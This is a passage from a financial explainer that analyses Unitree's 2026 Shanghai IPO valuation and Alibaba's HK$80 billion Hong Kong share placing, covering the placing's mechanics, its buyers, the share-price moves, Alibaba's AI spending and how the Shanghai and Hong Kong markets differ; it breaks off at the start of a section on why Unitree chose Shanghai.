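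Others doubted the robot business itself. An unnamed investor cited by Yicai Global said the whole robot sector was in a bubble because companies had yet to find a lasting way to make money. Analysts at HSBC had warned in July that the surge in robot shipments "could be illusionary". They did not expect it to last another year or two unless the AI models that control the robots improved significantly. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told Global Times that humanoids struggle to beat existing machines, such as industrial robots and robot vacuums. Pan said a real boom could come next year or in a decade.

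Several commentators called the fall a normal correction. The industry analyst Liu Dingding told Ma that the early valuation "did not belong to its current stage of development" and that many observers had expected a fall. Hu said prices were becoming more rational and was optimistic about the industry, because China has a complete supply chain and many possible uses for robots. These commentators mostly agree with Dong that the first-day price was too high, but differ with him about the industry's future. Even if robots become a huge business, 845 yuan may still have been too high a price for Unitree's shares.

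Yang Delong, chief economist at First Seafront Fund, went further, arguing on 20 August that the rally in technology shares could continue for years and that many of them had little further to fall after a slump in July. Unitree did not fit this forecast at first. Its shares closed at 687 yuan that day and fell another 41% by mid-October.

Nomura rated the shares a "buy" on their first day of trading, but its target price was 370 yuan, less than half that day's close and below any price since. The bank assumed that Unitree would be worth 25 times its 2027 sales, which implies sales of about 6 billion yuan that year. Revenue was 1.70 billion yuan in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 88% a year, compared with 55.7% in the first nine months of 2026. Even a forecast of much faster growth therefore justified only about half of the December price.

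On this evidence, Dong was right about the first-day price, and the shares still looked expensive in December. The price also moved too much for changes in the business to explain. Between mid-October and 10 November, Unitree's value rose by about 144 billion yuan, roughly 85 times its 2025 revenue. But a high price does not prove that the shares were in a bubble. If robots become capable of ordinary work in factories and homes, Unitree's profits could grow many times over, and the current ratios would be a poor guide to its worth.

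This depends above all on the AI models, which both HSBC and Unitree identify as a weak point. Wang says the turning point will come when a robot can follow spoken or written instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. He expects this to take two to three years at the earliest, and perhaps five to ten. Apple's results with the G1 are encouraging for the field, but Apple built the control system, so the results are better evidence that researchers like Unitree's hardware than that Unitree can solve the problem itself.

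If a shortage of tradable shares has been holding the price up, the price should weaken from August 2027, when lock-ups end for most of the strategic investors and perhaps some of the earlier owners, or sooner if investors sell in anticipation.

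## How did Alibaba sell HK$80 billion of shares in a weekend, and who bought them?

Alibaba sold the shares on Sunday 23 August through a group of banks, which offered them at a single price to professional investors outside the United States. Shareholders had already given the board permission to issue new shares, so the sale did not need a vote. Orders came to almost three times the shares on offer, and about 40% of the shares were due to go to state-owned funds and other long-term investors. On 1 December Alibaba closed at HK$87.35, 22.5% below the HK$112.70 the buyers paid.

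### The weekend

Trading ended in Hong Kong on Friday afternoon and in New York twelve hours later. A company that sells shares while both markets are closed avoids price moves as its banks collect orders, but it has to finish before trading starts again.

Investors ordered more than the whole offer within an hour of the launch, according to a Securities Times report in 东方财富网's *阿里新股配售定价112.7港元 中东、欧洲、亚洲主要主权基金参与认购* (2026).

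People familiar with the deal told Reuters that Alibaba had enlarged the sale because demand was strong, according to ARY News' *Alibaba launches $10 billion Hong Kong share placement to fund AI spending* (2026). If so, it probably did this before announcing the sale, because its first announcement already gave the figure of HK$80 billion. Banks often sound out a few large investors in confidence before a placing, which would explain why the sale grew before it was announced and why it happened so quickly.

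CICC, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and UBS led the sale, and Barclays, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan had smaller roles. The lead banks acted as Alibaba's agents to find at least six buyers. From Sunday night, they were also committed to buying any shares they could not sell.

Alibaba still faced some risk until the sale closed on Wednesday, because the banks could withdraw under their agreement if, for example, a major exchange suspended trading, a rating agency downgraded the company, or a serious change made the sale impracticable. Maples Group confirmed that the sale closed with the full HK$80 billion. The banks would have had to cover any shortfall, so this does not prove that every investor bought the shares it had agreed to buy.

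Alibaba expected the sale to cost it about HK$360 million (US$46 million), or 0.45% of the money raised. It would keep HK$112.19 of the HK$112.70 that investors paid for each share. Unitree's IPO cost 3% of the money raised, but its banks had to take a new company through months of review, while Alibaba's had to find buyers for a well-known stock over a weekend.

### Why Alibaba could sell so quickly

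At Alibaba's annual meeting on 25 September 2025, shareholders gave the board a general mandate, which is permission to issue new shares without asking them again. It covered up to 1,907,598,428 shares, or 10% of the shares then in issue. Hong Kong's listing rules allow up to 20%.

The board had not used any of the mandate before August 2026. The placing used 37% of it, leaving room for almost 1.2 billion more shares before the mandate lapses, at the next annual meeting at the latest. The new shares equalled 3.70% of those already in issue.

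A general mandate saves time but leaves shareholders with less protection. They vote on a maximum number of shares up to a year ahead, without knowing the price or what the money is for. In a placing, they also have no right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company. Their main protection is a rule that generally bars discounts of 20% or more on shares sold this way.

Alibaba also avoided registering the shares in the United States by selling only to non-US investors. American law normally requires a company to register shares before offering them to the public, but a rule called Regulation S exempts sales made outside the country. American funds could still buy existing shares in Hong Kong or ADSs in New York. They lost little by missing the sale, because on Monday they could buy at about the placing price.

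Alibaba also did not have to wait for approval from Beijing. It only had to report the sale to the CSRC within three working days of completion, under the rules for companies selling more shares on an overseas exchange where they are already listed. Unitree had to wait for the CSRC to register its IPO before taking orders.

In return for the banks' commitment, Alibaba accepted the 90-day lock-up that ended on 24 November. During that period, it could not issue new shares or bonds that convert into shares, or announce a plan to issue either. The banks could have agreed to end the lock-up early. It applied only to Alibaba's own securities, so it did not stop the company from preparing to list its chipmaking arm, T-Head.

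### One price, three discounts

News reports gave Alibaba's discount as either 8.4% or 3.6%, and the company's filing also gives 9.0%. All three are correct because each is the discount of the HK$112.70 sale price to a different reference price.

| Compared with | Price per share | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close in Hong Kong | about HK$123.00 | 8.4% |
| Friday's close in New York (US$119.34 per ADS) | HK$116.95 | 3.6% |
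| Average of the last five closes in New York (US$126.33 per ADS) | HK$123.80 | 9.0% |

Alibaba compared the price of an ADS with that of a Hong Kong share by converting the ADS price into Hong Kong dollars and dividing by eight. At an exchange rate of HK$7.8399 to the US dollar, Friday's ADS close of US$119.34 equals HK$116.95 per share.

The first two discounts differ because Alibaba's shares fell about 5% between Friday's close in Hong Kong and the later close in New York, before the company had announced anything. The 3.6% figure is the best measure of what Alibaba gave up to sell so many shares at once, because it uses the last price before the deal. By that measure, the discount was worth HK$4.25 a share, or HK$3.0 billion (US$385 million) in all. The 8.4% figure is more useful to Hong Kong shareholders who wanted to know where the shares might open on Monday.

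Alibaba sold the shares after its share price had rebounded. In June its Hong Kong shares had fallen below HK$100 for the first time since April 2025, according to 东方财富网's *港股阿里巴巴跌破100港元 创2025年4月以来新低* (2026). At HK$100, it would have had to issue 800 million shares to raise HK$80 billion. But the placing price was still far below what the company had hoped for a year earlier. In September 2025 it sold US$3.17 billion of bonds that holders can exchange for ADSs at US$193.15 each. The placing price was equivalent to US$115 per ADS, 40% less, although companies usually set the exchange price of such bonds well above the market price.

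### Who bought the shares

Alibaba has not named the buyers. Hong Kong's rules require a company to name them only when there are fewer than six. According to the filing, the buyers were professional, institutional or other investors with no connection to the company, which ruled out Alibaba's own directors.

Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Three of them said investors ordered US$28 billion of shares, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. Of this, US$6 billion came from sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments, and long-only investors, which buy shares to hold and do not bet on falling prices. Two of the people said these two groups would get about 40% of the shares.

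Those figures are enough to estimate how much of its order each group received.

| | Ordered | Received | Part of the order filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-only and sovereign investors | US$6 billion | about US$4.1 billion | 68% |
| Everyone else | US$22 billion | about US$6.1 billion | 28% |
| All investors | US$28 billion | US$10.2 billion | 36% |

The banks favoured long-term holders, who received about two thirds of what they asked for. Companies like such buyers because they are less likely to sell immediately. But their orders added up to only 59% of the sale, so Alibaba needed other buyers, probably including many hedge funds, to raise the full HK$80 billion.

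The Securities Times gave a rosier account, reporting that most of the shares went to sovereign funds and other long-term investors. For that to be true, those investors must have received more than 85% of the US$6 billion of shares they ordered. Reuters' figure is more believable because it is specific and comes from two people, but neither account has a named source.

Orders for Alibaba's shares are better evidence of real demand than orders for Unitree's. Investors could pad a bid for Unitree with little risk, but one who doubled an order for Alibaba might have had to pay for a large part of it three days later. Some investors probably still padded their Alibaba orders, especially if they expected the banks to cut them.

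One person told Reuters that the buyers included the Qatar Investment Authority, the investment firm Hillhouse and Norges, which manages Norway's wealth fund. None of the three immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, and no report gives the size of their purchases. The Securities Times also mentioned sovereign funds from the Middle East, Europe and Asia, but did not name them.

Winston Ma, who used to run the North American office of China's sovereign fund, told Reuters that these investors know about the technology dispute between the United States and China but are "compartmentalizing it". He thinks they are more comfortable with Chinese cloud computing and openly released AI models than with restricted chips. The two are hard to separate at Alibaba, which also designs chips and planned to spend some of the new money on them.

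### Why the shares fell on Monday

Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 10.5% on Monday 24 August, to about HK$110. 凤凰网's *万亿巨头百亿配股反跌10%，股价一度跌破发行价* (2026) put the price at HK$110.50 at 11 am, so investors in the placing had a paper loss before paying for their shares. The shares recovered to close at HK$112.50, down 8.5%, according to now財經's *阿里收挫8.5% 蔡崇信吳泳銘斥逾億掃貨*.

This is consistent with the reports of strong demand, because investors ordered US$28 billion of shares at HK$112.70, not at Friday's price of HK$123. The shares closed just 20 Hong Kong cents below HK$112.70.

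More than half of the day's fall also reflected an earlier drop in New York. The ADSs fell there on Friday while Hong Kong was closed, so the Hong Kong shares would probably have opened at about HK$117 on Monday even without the placing. From that level, they fell 3.8% to HK$112.50. Part of that drop came from the wider market, as the Hang Seng index of large Hong Kong shares lost 492 points, or about 1.9%, though Alibaba's own fall contributed to the index's loss.

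Alibaba's market value fell by HK$201.3 billion in Hong Kong that day, two and a half times the amount the company had raised. About HK$116 billion of this matches the earlier drop in New York, and the remaining HK$85 billion is slightly more than the placing.

Dilution accounts for very little of that remainder. If Alibaba was worth HK$116.95 a share and sold 3.57% of the enlarged company at HK$112.70, each share should have lost only HK$0.15 in value, provided the new cash was worth its face value. The shares actually fell HK$4.45. Some of the rest was probably the discount needed to attract buyers for 710 million shares at once, and some reflected doubt about whether Alibaba would spend the money well. A week earlier it had reported a 75% fall in quarterly profit, mainly because of spending on AI. Yang Tingwu of the asset manager Tongheng Investment told Reuters that "Alibaba's DNA is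 in e-commerce, not advanced tech" and that rivals would probably out-innovate it however much it spent on hardware.

Short sellers added to the pressure on Monday by selling 127 million Alibaba shares for HK$14.2 billion, both records for the company, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴卖空额近142亿港元创历史新高 折让配股后股价走弱* (2026). Unlike Unitree's shares, Alibaba's were easy to borrow. JPMorgan and Citigroup alone had almost 1.4 billion of them, or 7% of the company, available to lend, according to their June and July disclosures.

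Some of the short sellers may have been investors in the placing. Such an investor can sell borrowed shares on Monday and return the new shares after receiving them on Wednesday. This locks in a profit if the Monday price is above HK$112.70. But the average short sale was at about HK$112, so most of these trades would have limited a loss at best. Other short sellers were presumably betting that the price would fall further.

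Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, bought shares in the market that day. Tsai paid HK$80.7 million for 720,000 shares and Wu paid HK$39.1 million for 350,000. Both paid slightly less per share than the investors in the placing. Analysts took the purchases as a sign of confidence in Alibaba's AI plans, but they were small relative to the two men's holdings. Tsai already owned more than 270 million shares, so he increased his stake by about a quarter of one per cent.

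### Was it a record?

Reuters and Simpson Thacher both called the placing the largest sale of new shares ever by a Hong Kong-listed company. The record excludes sales of existing shares, which raise no money for the company itself. The investment company Prosus made a larger sale of that kind in 2021, when it sold HK$114 billion of its shares in Hong Kong-listed Tencent.

Even if it is limited to new shares, the record claim is too broad. HSBC, which is listed in Hong Kong as well as London, raised £12.5 billion (about US$18 billion at the time) from its existing shareholders in 2009. Bank of China, also listed in Hong Kong, raised 165 billion yuan in 2025 by selling mainland shares to China's finance ministry. Both sums are well above Alibaba's US$10.2 billion. The record probably covers only shares that banks market to outside investors, and under that definition the claim is plausible.

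Reuters also ranked the sale as the world's third-largest follow-on offering of new shares in 2026 as of August, behind Alphabet's, at nearly US$85 billion, and Intel's, at US$20 billion.

### The share price since August

Alibaba's shares had fallen almost 6% by midday on 22 October, back below HK$100, according to 金融界. They recovered some of the loss in early November, rising more than 8% on the 5th as the Hang Seng gained 3.67%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨3.67% 阿里巴巴涨超8%* (2026). A week later they fell 6.8% in a day to HK$93.80, the worst performance in the index, according to now財經's *恒指走勢丨全日埋單跌307點險守兩萬四 科指挫逾2%*.

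| 2026 | Price (HK$) | Compared with the placing price |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August, close | about 123.00 | +9.1% |
| 24 August, low | about 110.10 | −2.3% |
| 24 August, close | 112.50 | −0.2% |
| 22 October, midday | below 100 | more than 11% lower |
| 11 November, close | about 100.60 | −10.7% |
| 12 November, close | 93.80 | −16.8% |
| 1 December, close | 87.35 | −22.5% |

The December price comes from now財經's *恒指走勢丨12月開局回吐101點 科指跌逾2%*. The shares fell another 2.84% on 4 December, while the Hang Seng fell 1.17%, according to 金融界.

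At the December price of HK$87.35, the 710 million new shares were worth HK$62 billion, HK$18 billion (US$2.3 billion) less than investors had paid for them. In hindsight, Alibaba sold at a good time, because raising the same amount at that price would have required about 916 million shares, 29% more than it issued.

The weak market explains perhaps half of the fall. Between the close on 24 August and 1 December, Alibaba lost 22% and the Hang Seng lost roughly 11%. now財經's *【港股收市】恒指跌307點 阿里急瀉6% 領展績後彈高3%* blamed the drop on 12 November on worries about the supply of Nvidia chips to China, and said investors were waiting to see how the market would value T-Head. These concerns have more to do with Alibaba's AI business than with the extra shares, which investors had known about since August.

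More bad news about chips followed on 23 November, when the US Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American exports, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. This does not seem to have hurt Alibaba's shares more than those of its peers. Alibaba's shares fell 6.9% from 12 November to 1 December, while the Hang Seng Tech index fell 8.8%.

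The lock-up ended the day after that announcement, so Alibaba has been free to sell more shares since then. No new share sale appears in 鉅亨網's Alibaba headlines up to 2 December, and one of similar size would probably have been reported there. At this price, Alibaba would have to sell a larger stake in the company to raise the same amount.

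## Why did Alibaba need new shareholders' money for AI, and what has it done since?

When Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August 2026, it was spending much more on chips and data centres than its businesses brought in, and it expects this to continue until mid-2028. Without the new shares, it would probably have ended up with more debt than cash by then. It did not need the money to pay its bills in August, as its cash and easily sold investments exceeded its debts by about 208 billion yuan (US$31 billion) at the end of June.

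Since the sale, Alibaba's cloud revenue has grown faster and its cash outflow has shrunk. But in November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that new controls on computing equipment could make the company scale back its plans.

### What the June accounts showed

The 75% fall in Alibaba's quarterly profit is a poor measure of what AI was costing the company. According to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), net profit fell by 31.9 billion yuan from a year earlier. About a third of this came from the division that develops AI models and applications, whose loss grew by 10.6 billion yuan to 13.9 billion. Most of the rest came from items that had little to do with AI: lower investment gains, a higher tax bill, a write-down of past acquisitions and a €550 million fine from the European Commission.

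研外之意 reported in *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本* that JPMorgan analysts also thought the headline figure was misleading. They pointed out that adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, was 7% above their forecast. But EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, and most of the cost of AI will eventually appear there.

Little of this spending has been deducted from profit so far. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan (US$10 billion) on capital expenditure in the June quarter but recorded only 11.8 billion yuan of depreciation. If the new equipment lasts five years, the quarter's purchases will reduce profit by about 3.4 billion yuan every quarter until 2031.

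Alibaba's cash and liquid investments fell by 46 billion yuan in the quarter to 474.5 billion (US$70 billion), mostly because free cash flow was negative. They had been 573.9 billion yuan at the end of September 2025, according to Alibaba. Its loans and bonds came to 266.5 billion yuan.

### What Alibaba is building

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (US$56 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Wu told analysts on 20 August that it had spent 190 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

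The placing raised about 69 billion yuan after costs. That is 18% of the three-year plan, but only about as much as Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter.

Wu warned against multiplying the June figure by four, because hardware deliveries come in bursts. Even so, the total will probably exceed 380 billion yuan. Alibaba spent another 50.5 billion in the September quarter, and at that rate it would reach that total by mid-2027, more than half a year early. Its managers had suggested in November 2025 that 380 billion might be "on the low side", according to an AI-generated summary of that quarter's call published by MarketBeat (2025).

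The "full stack" that the placing is paying for has four layers:

- **Chips.** Alibaba's T-Head unit designs AI processors as well as chips for general computing, storage and networking. It had shipped more than 500,000 of its previous generation of AI chips by August, and over 650 outside customers use its chips through Alibaba's cloud.
- **Data centres.** Alibaba rents out computing power from these and also uses it for its own products. It says it can now deliver a very large AI data centre in 100 days.
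- **Models.** The Qwen family includes Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August. Anyone can download it, but many customers pay to run Qwen and other models on Alibaba's computers.
- **Applications.** The Qwen app is for consumers, and QwenWork carries out office tasks for companies.

Only the first two layers make money. In the June quarter, the division that combines cloud computing and chips had an adjusted operating profit of 5.6 billion yuan, while models and applications lost 13.9 billion on revenue of 3.3 billion. Alibaba's e-commerce business earned 39.7 billion and is still funding its AI.

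Wu argues that Alibaba should invest in every layer because nobody knows which will be the most valuable. He expects chips and cloud infrastructure to earn the most in the short term. He thinks that charging customers for each use of a model, the main way of selling models today, is temporary, and that the larger profits will come from AI that delivers finished work. Owning all four layers protects Alibaba if he is wrong about which will earn the most and when, but it means paying for layers that may never earn much.

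### Why sell shares instead of borrowing?

Three days before the placing, Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, told analysts on a call that the company's strong balance sheet gave it confidence to invest. Nobody on the call mentioned a share sale. Xu listed share buybacks among the company's priorities, although 研外之意 reported that Alibaba had put them on hold. Alibaba had bought back 13.4 million shares from April to June at an average of about HK$95, and in the placing it sold 53 times as many at HK$112.70.

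Alibaba's public statements say more about what the money is for than about why it chose to sell shares. The alternatives had different costs.

| Way to pay | Amount at the end of June | Cost to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and liquid investments | 474.5 billion yuan available | Lost interest and a smaller reserve |
| Bank loans and ordinary bonds | 202.3 billion yuan owed | Interest of roughly 4.6% a year, then repayment |
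| Convertible notes | 54.9 billion yuan owed | Interest of about 0.6% a year, then either repayment or dilution |
| Exchangeable bonds | 9.3 billion yuan owed | Repayment, or giving up shares that Alibaba owns in another company |
| New shares | – | No interest or repayment, but permanent dilution |

The interest rates are estimates based on what Alibaba paid in the June quarter, and new borrowing could cost more or less.

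At those rates, borrowing 69 billion yuan through loans or ordinary bonds would cost about 3.2 billion yuan a year. The new shareholders own 3.57% of Alibaba. At the June quarter's level, their share of its profit, excluding investment gains and one-off items, would be about 3.0 billion yuan a year. Selling shares therefore costs existing shareholders about the same as borrowing at first.

If AI later doubles Alibaba's profit, the new shareholders' portion will double to about 6 billion yuan a year, while the interest on a fixed-rate bond would have stayed the same. If the AI investment fails, the new shareholders will bear some of the loss and Alibaba will owe them nothing. Selling shares is safer for the company, but existing shareholders will have given up a lot of profit for that safety if Wu's forecasts come true.

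Convertible notes looked cheaper than either, because investors accept very low interest in return for the right to turn them into shares. By March 2026 Alibaba had spent all but US$518 million of the US$3.17 billion it raised this way in September 2025. But on 1 December its Hong Kong share price was equivalent to about US$89 per ADS, less than half the conversion price, so it currently looks as if Alibaba will have to repay the notes in cash.

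Alibaba most likely chose to sell shares because of how long its heavy spending will last. In November, Wu said he expected cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028, which starts seven quarters after the end of September 2026. If Alibaba's free cash outflow stays at the September quarter's 34.5 billion yuan, it will use 241 billion yuan over those seven quarters. Its net cash after the placing and the September quarter's outflow was about 242 billion yuan, just about enough to last until then. Without the placing, it would end the period with net debt of about 68 billion yuan.

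This calculation leaves out dividends, buybacks and any investments that Alibaba sells, and the company's cash outflow could easily be larger. At the June quarter's rate, Alibaba would have net debt of about 71 billion yuan by mid-2028 even with the placing. It is large enough to borrow that much, but it would be borrowing at the end of its heaviest period of spending, before it knew whether the spending had paid off. Raising the money from shareholders in advance, after the share price had rebounded, reduced that risk.

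Wu also said Alibaba could use less of its own cash by building data centres with partners and charging customers in advance. Customers' prepayments for cloud services helped in the September quarter, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出* (2026).

### Will the equipment pay for itself in three years?

Wu told analysts that the return on AI equipment was highly certain and that, at current profit margins, Alibaba earns back the cost in about three years. He hopes to shorten that to two and a half years as margins improve, though some accounts give this as the current figure. 界面新闻's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026) reported that he thought even two years was possible.

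Whether a three-year payback is good depends on how long the equipment keeps bringing in money. Xu assumed a useful life of five years, which leaves two years of profit after the cost is recovered. The table shows the result if the equipment brings in the same amount of cash each year and is worthless after five years.

| Time to earn back the cost | Cash from 100 yuan of equipment over five years | Yearly return |
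|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 200 yuan | 29% |
| 3 years | 167 yuan | 20% |
| 4 years | 125 yuan | 8% |
| 5 years | 100 yuan | 0% |

A return of 20% a year would be excellent and well above Alibaba's cost of borrowing, but it is sensitive to prices. If competition or a glut of computing power cut the cash from each server by a quarter, payback would lengthen to four years and the return would fall to 8%.

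Wu gave two reasons to expect prices to hold up. He said the industry agrees that the shortage of AI computing power will last until at least 2030, and that Nvidia V100 chips Alibaba bought in 2018 are still running at full capacity. If new chips also lasted eight years, a three-year payback would mean an annual return of about 29%. However, the old chips may be busy only because of the shortage, in which case their use isn't separate evidence that prices will hold up. The shortage also matters less for later purchases, since equipment bought in 2028 would be used mostly after 2030.

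The claim also leaves out some large costs. It is based on gross margin, which subtracts the direct cost of providing a service but not most of the cost of developing new models or advertising the Qwen app. So a server can pay for itself in three years even if Alibaba's AI business as a whole loses money.

Before the June quarter, Alibaba had spent about 122 billion yuan under its three-year plan. Over the year to June, the quarterly operating profit of its cloud and chip division rose by 3.2 billion yuan, and quarterly depreciation across the whole company rose by 4.9 billion. Depreciation uses no cash, so adding it back gives at most 8.1 billion yuan of extra cash profit a quarter. As a rough estimate, Alibaba would need almost four years at that rate to earn back the 122 billion.

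That estimate could be too high, because some of the equipment was new and had barely begun to generate revenue. It could also be too low, because it attributes all the extra depreciation to the cloud division and counts profit on sales to other parts of Alibaba. Three years is therefore possible, but the accounts do not support calling it highly certain.

Alibaba's own managers were less confident nine months earlier, in November 2025, when they said the payoff was hard to quantify, according to MarketBeat's summary. Outsiders have mostly doubted the company's prospects rather than Wu's calculations. Fund manager Yang Tingwu, for example, expected rivals to out-innovate Alibaba. The journalist 饶 (2026) wrote in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba still had to prove it could keep its equipment busy enough to produce lasting cash returns.

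Goldman Sachs, UBS and Jefferies were more optimistic. In August, all three correctly predicted that cloud growth would pass 50% in the September quarter. UBS also raised its target price to US$206 per ADS, about 79% above the placing price, which implied that Alibaba was selling its shares far too cheaply.

### Faster growth in the September quarter

Alibaba published its next results on 19 November. They were the first to cover the period in which it received the placing money.

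| Billion yuan | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269.0 | 271.5 |
| Net profit for shareholders | 10.5 | 64.5 |
| Net profit without investment gains, staff share awards and one-off items | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| Cloud and chips: revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud and chips: adjusted operating profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI models and applications: adjusted operating profit | −13.9 | −10.5 |
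| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cash from operations | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Net profit jumped to 64.5 billion yuan mainly because of gains on investments, so the jump is as misleading as the fall in June. Without those gains and other unusual items, profit was slightly lower than in June and well below the 26.6 billion yuan analysts expected, according to 饶.

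Cloud revenue grew 53% from a year earlier, compared with 45% in the June quarter, and sales to outside customers grew 64%. Revenue from AI-related products rose 45% in three months. In August, Wu had forecast that these products would soon bring in almost US$10 billion a year, and by the September quarter they had passed that rate.

Alibaba's AI businesses also came closer to covering their running costs. The cloud and chip division and the models and applications division together lost 1.7 billion yuan, down from 8.2 billion in June. If both trends continue, the two could soon make a combined profit. But cloud also includes ordinary computing services, and these figures leave out most of the cost of equipment that Alibaba has just bought.

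Alibaba's cash outflow shrank in the September quarter only because the company spent 17 billion yuan less on equipment than in the June quarter. Its cash from operations fell by 7 billion. The outflow was 34.5 billion yuan, up from 21.8 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026). Over the June and September quarters, Alibaba used up 79 billion yuan, more than it raised in the placing.

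### The November warning

In September, Wu said that Alibaba's data centres would exceed 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032. Drawing that much electricity would take the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. On the November results call, he said Alibaba might lower this target because policies on computing had changed greatly around the world. Capital expenditure could also fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

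Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% in 2027, down from 53% in the latest quarter. He blamed new export controls on computing equipment and uncertainty about supplies. The Chinese business news site Caixin reported that he expected growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, as more Chinese-made computing equipment becomes available.

He kept the target of more than US$100 billion a year in cloud sales to outside customers by 2030. In the June quarter, these sales were running at about US$21 billion a year, judging by Alibaba's statement that AI-related products made up 35% of them. Reaching the target would take growth of about 48% a year for four years. Alibaba's 64% growth in September put it ahead of that pace, but it will probably fall behind again in 2027.

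Wu also said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's largest period of sustained investment. Even if Alibaba cuts its planned spending, it may still spend more than it does now, so it will probably need the money it raised in August. More of it will go to Chinese suppliers and to T-Head, which Alibaba expects to provide most of its additional AI computing power after 2027.

This makes T-Head central to the forecast of positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. In August, Wu gave analysts a rule for how fast Alibaba can grow without using up cash. If equipment earns back its cost in three years, every 100 yuan spent on it brings in 33 yuan a year, enough to expand by 33%. A payback period of two and a half years would allow 40% growth.

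By the same rule, growth of 50% in 2028 would pay for itself only if the payback time fell to two years. The rule also underestimates spending, because it ignores the cost of replacing old equipment. If servers last five years, a three-year payback supports growth of only about 20%, and a two-year payback about 41%. To grow by 50% and still have cash left over, Alibaba would therefore need much cheaper chips, continued funding from its e-commerce profits, or both.

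T-Head could provide the cheaper chips. Wu said chips and storage are the most expensive parts of an AI data centre, and that using its own chips saves Alibaba from paying other suppliers' high prices. T-Head plans to release its next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, commercially in the first quarter of 2027, but Alibaba also has to get it made in very large numbers. The August share sale gave Alibaba the money to expand, and its growth now depends more on how many chips it can get.

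## Why did one company use Shanghai and the other Hong Kong?

Alibaba sold its shares in Hong Kong because they already traded there, so it could raise money from investors around the world in a weekend. Unitree was not listed anywhere. As a mainland company in an industry the Chinese government promotes, it could get a quick review in Shanghai and sell to mainland investors, who were paying very high prices for technology shares. In principle, each company could have used the other market, but Shanghai would have been much slower for Alibaba, and Hong Kong would probably have been less attractive for Unitree.

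### How the two markets differ

| | STAR Market, Shanghai | Hong Kong Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who may list | Technology companies, nearly all from the mainland | Companies in most industries, from the mainland or abroad |
| Who reviews an IPO | The exchange, then the CSRC | The exchange and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission; mainland companies also file with the CSRC |
| How long an IPO takes | Five months from application to trading for Unitree; often more than a year in the past | Usually several months, with a long queue in 2026 |
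| How the price is set | Institutions bid under rules that remove the highest bids | Banks collect orders and agree a price with the company |
| Who may buy | Mainland institutions, individuals with at least 500,000 yuan (US$74,000), and some foreign institutions | Investors worldwide, including mainland investors through a trading link |
| Currency | Yuan | Hong Kong dollars |
| Taking the money out of the mainland | Needs official clearance | Not an issue, as the money arrives outside the mainland |
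| Selling more shares later | Usually takes months | Can take days |

The last row matters most for a company that is already listed. A mainland company that wants to sell new shares to a few investors normally needs its shareholders to approve the plan, the exchange to review it and the CSRC to register it. The buyers must then hold the shares for at least six months, which investors in Alibaba's placing did not have to do.

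On 9 February 2026 the mainland exchanges announced looser rules that let unprofitable technology companies raise more money six months after their IPOs, according to Trivium China's *China’s stock markets ease funding rules for tech startups* (2026). Hong Kong also makes newly listed companies wait about six months, but after that, a company with a general mandate can still raise money much faster there than on the mainland.

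The currency also suited each company. Alibaba can use its Hong Kong dollars to pay for data centres abroad without Beijing's permission. To spend them on the mainland, it has to lend to or invest in its subsidiaries there and register the transfer. Unitree would need clearance to invest its yuan abroad, but it develops and builds its robots in China.

Many companies eventually list in both markets. According to figures in KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026), 24 companies already listed on the mainland raised HK$121.7 billion (US$15.5 billion) by adding a Hong Kong listing in the first half of 2026, 58% of all the IPO money raised there. The AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong first, in January, and now want to list on the mainland too. Unitree could add a Hong Kong listing later.

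### Why Alibaba did not go to Shanghai

Alibaba's parent is a Cayman Islands company. Mainland rules allow some very large companies from outside the mainland to list in Shanghai, and China Mobile, a Hong Kong company, did so in January 2022. But to list there, Alibaba would have needed a new IPO with a full review. If it had applied in late August 2026 and taken as long as Unitree, its Shanghai shares would have started trading in January 2027. By early December, its Hong Kong share price had already fallen well below the placing price.

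A sale in New York could also have been quick, but it would have been subject to American registration rules at a time when the US government was restricting both Chinese technology companies and US investment in them.

A start-up with Alibaba's structure would find it harder to list in Hong Kong today. In March 2026 the CSRC said it had told some "red-chip" companies, which have a foreign parent but own businesses in China, to unwind that structure, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI Startup StepFun Prepares IPO by Unwinding Offshore Finance Structure* (2026). StepFun, an AI developer planning a Hong Kong IPO, began unwinding its structure. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was still deciding whether it had to do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. Alibaba had already been listed for years, and only had to report its share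 sale to the CSRC afterwards.

### Why Unitree chose Shanghai

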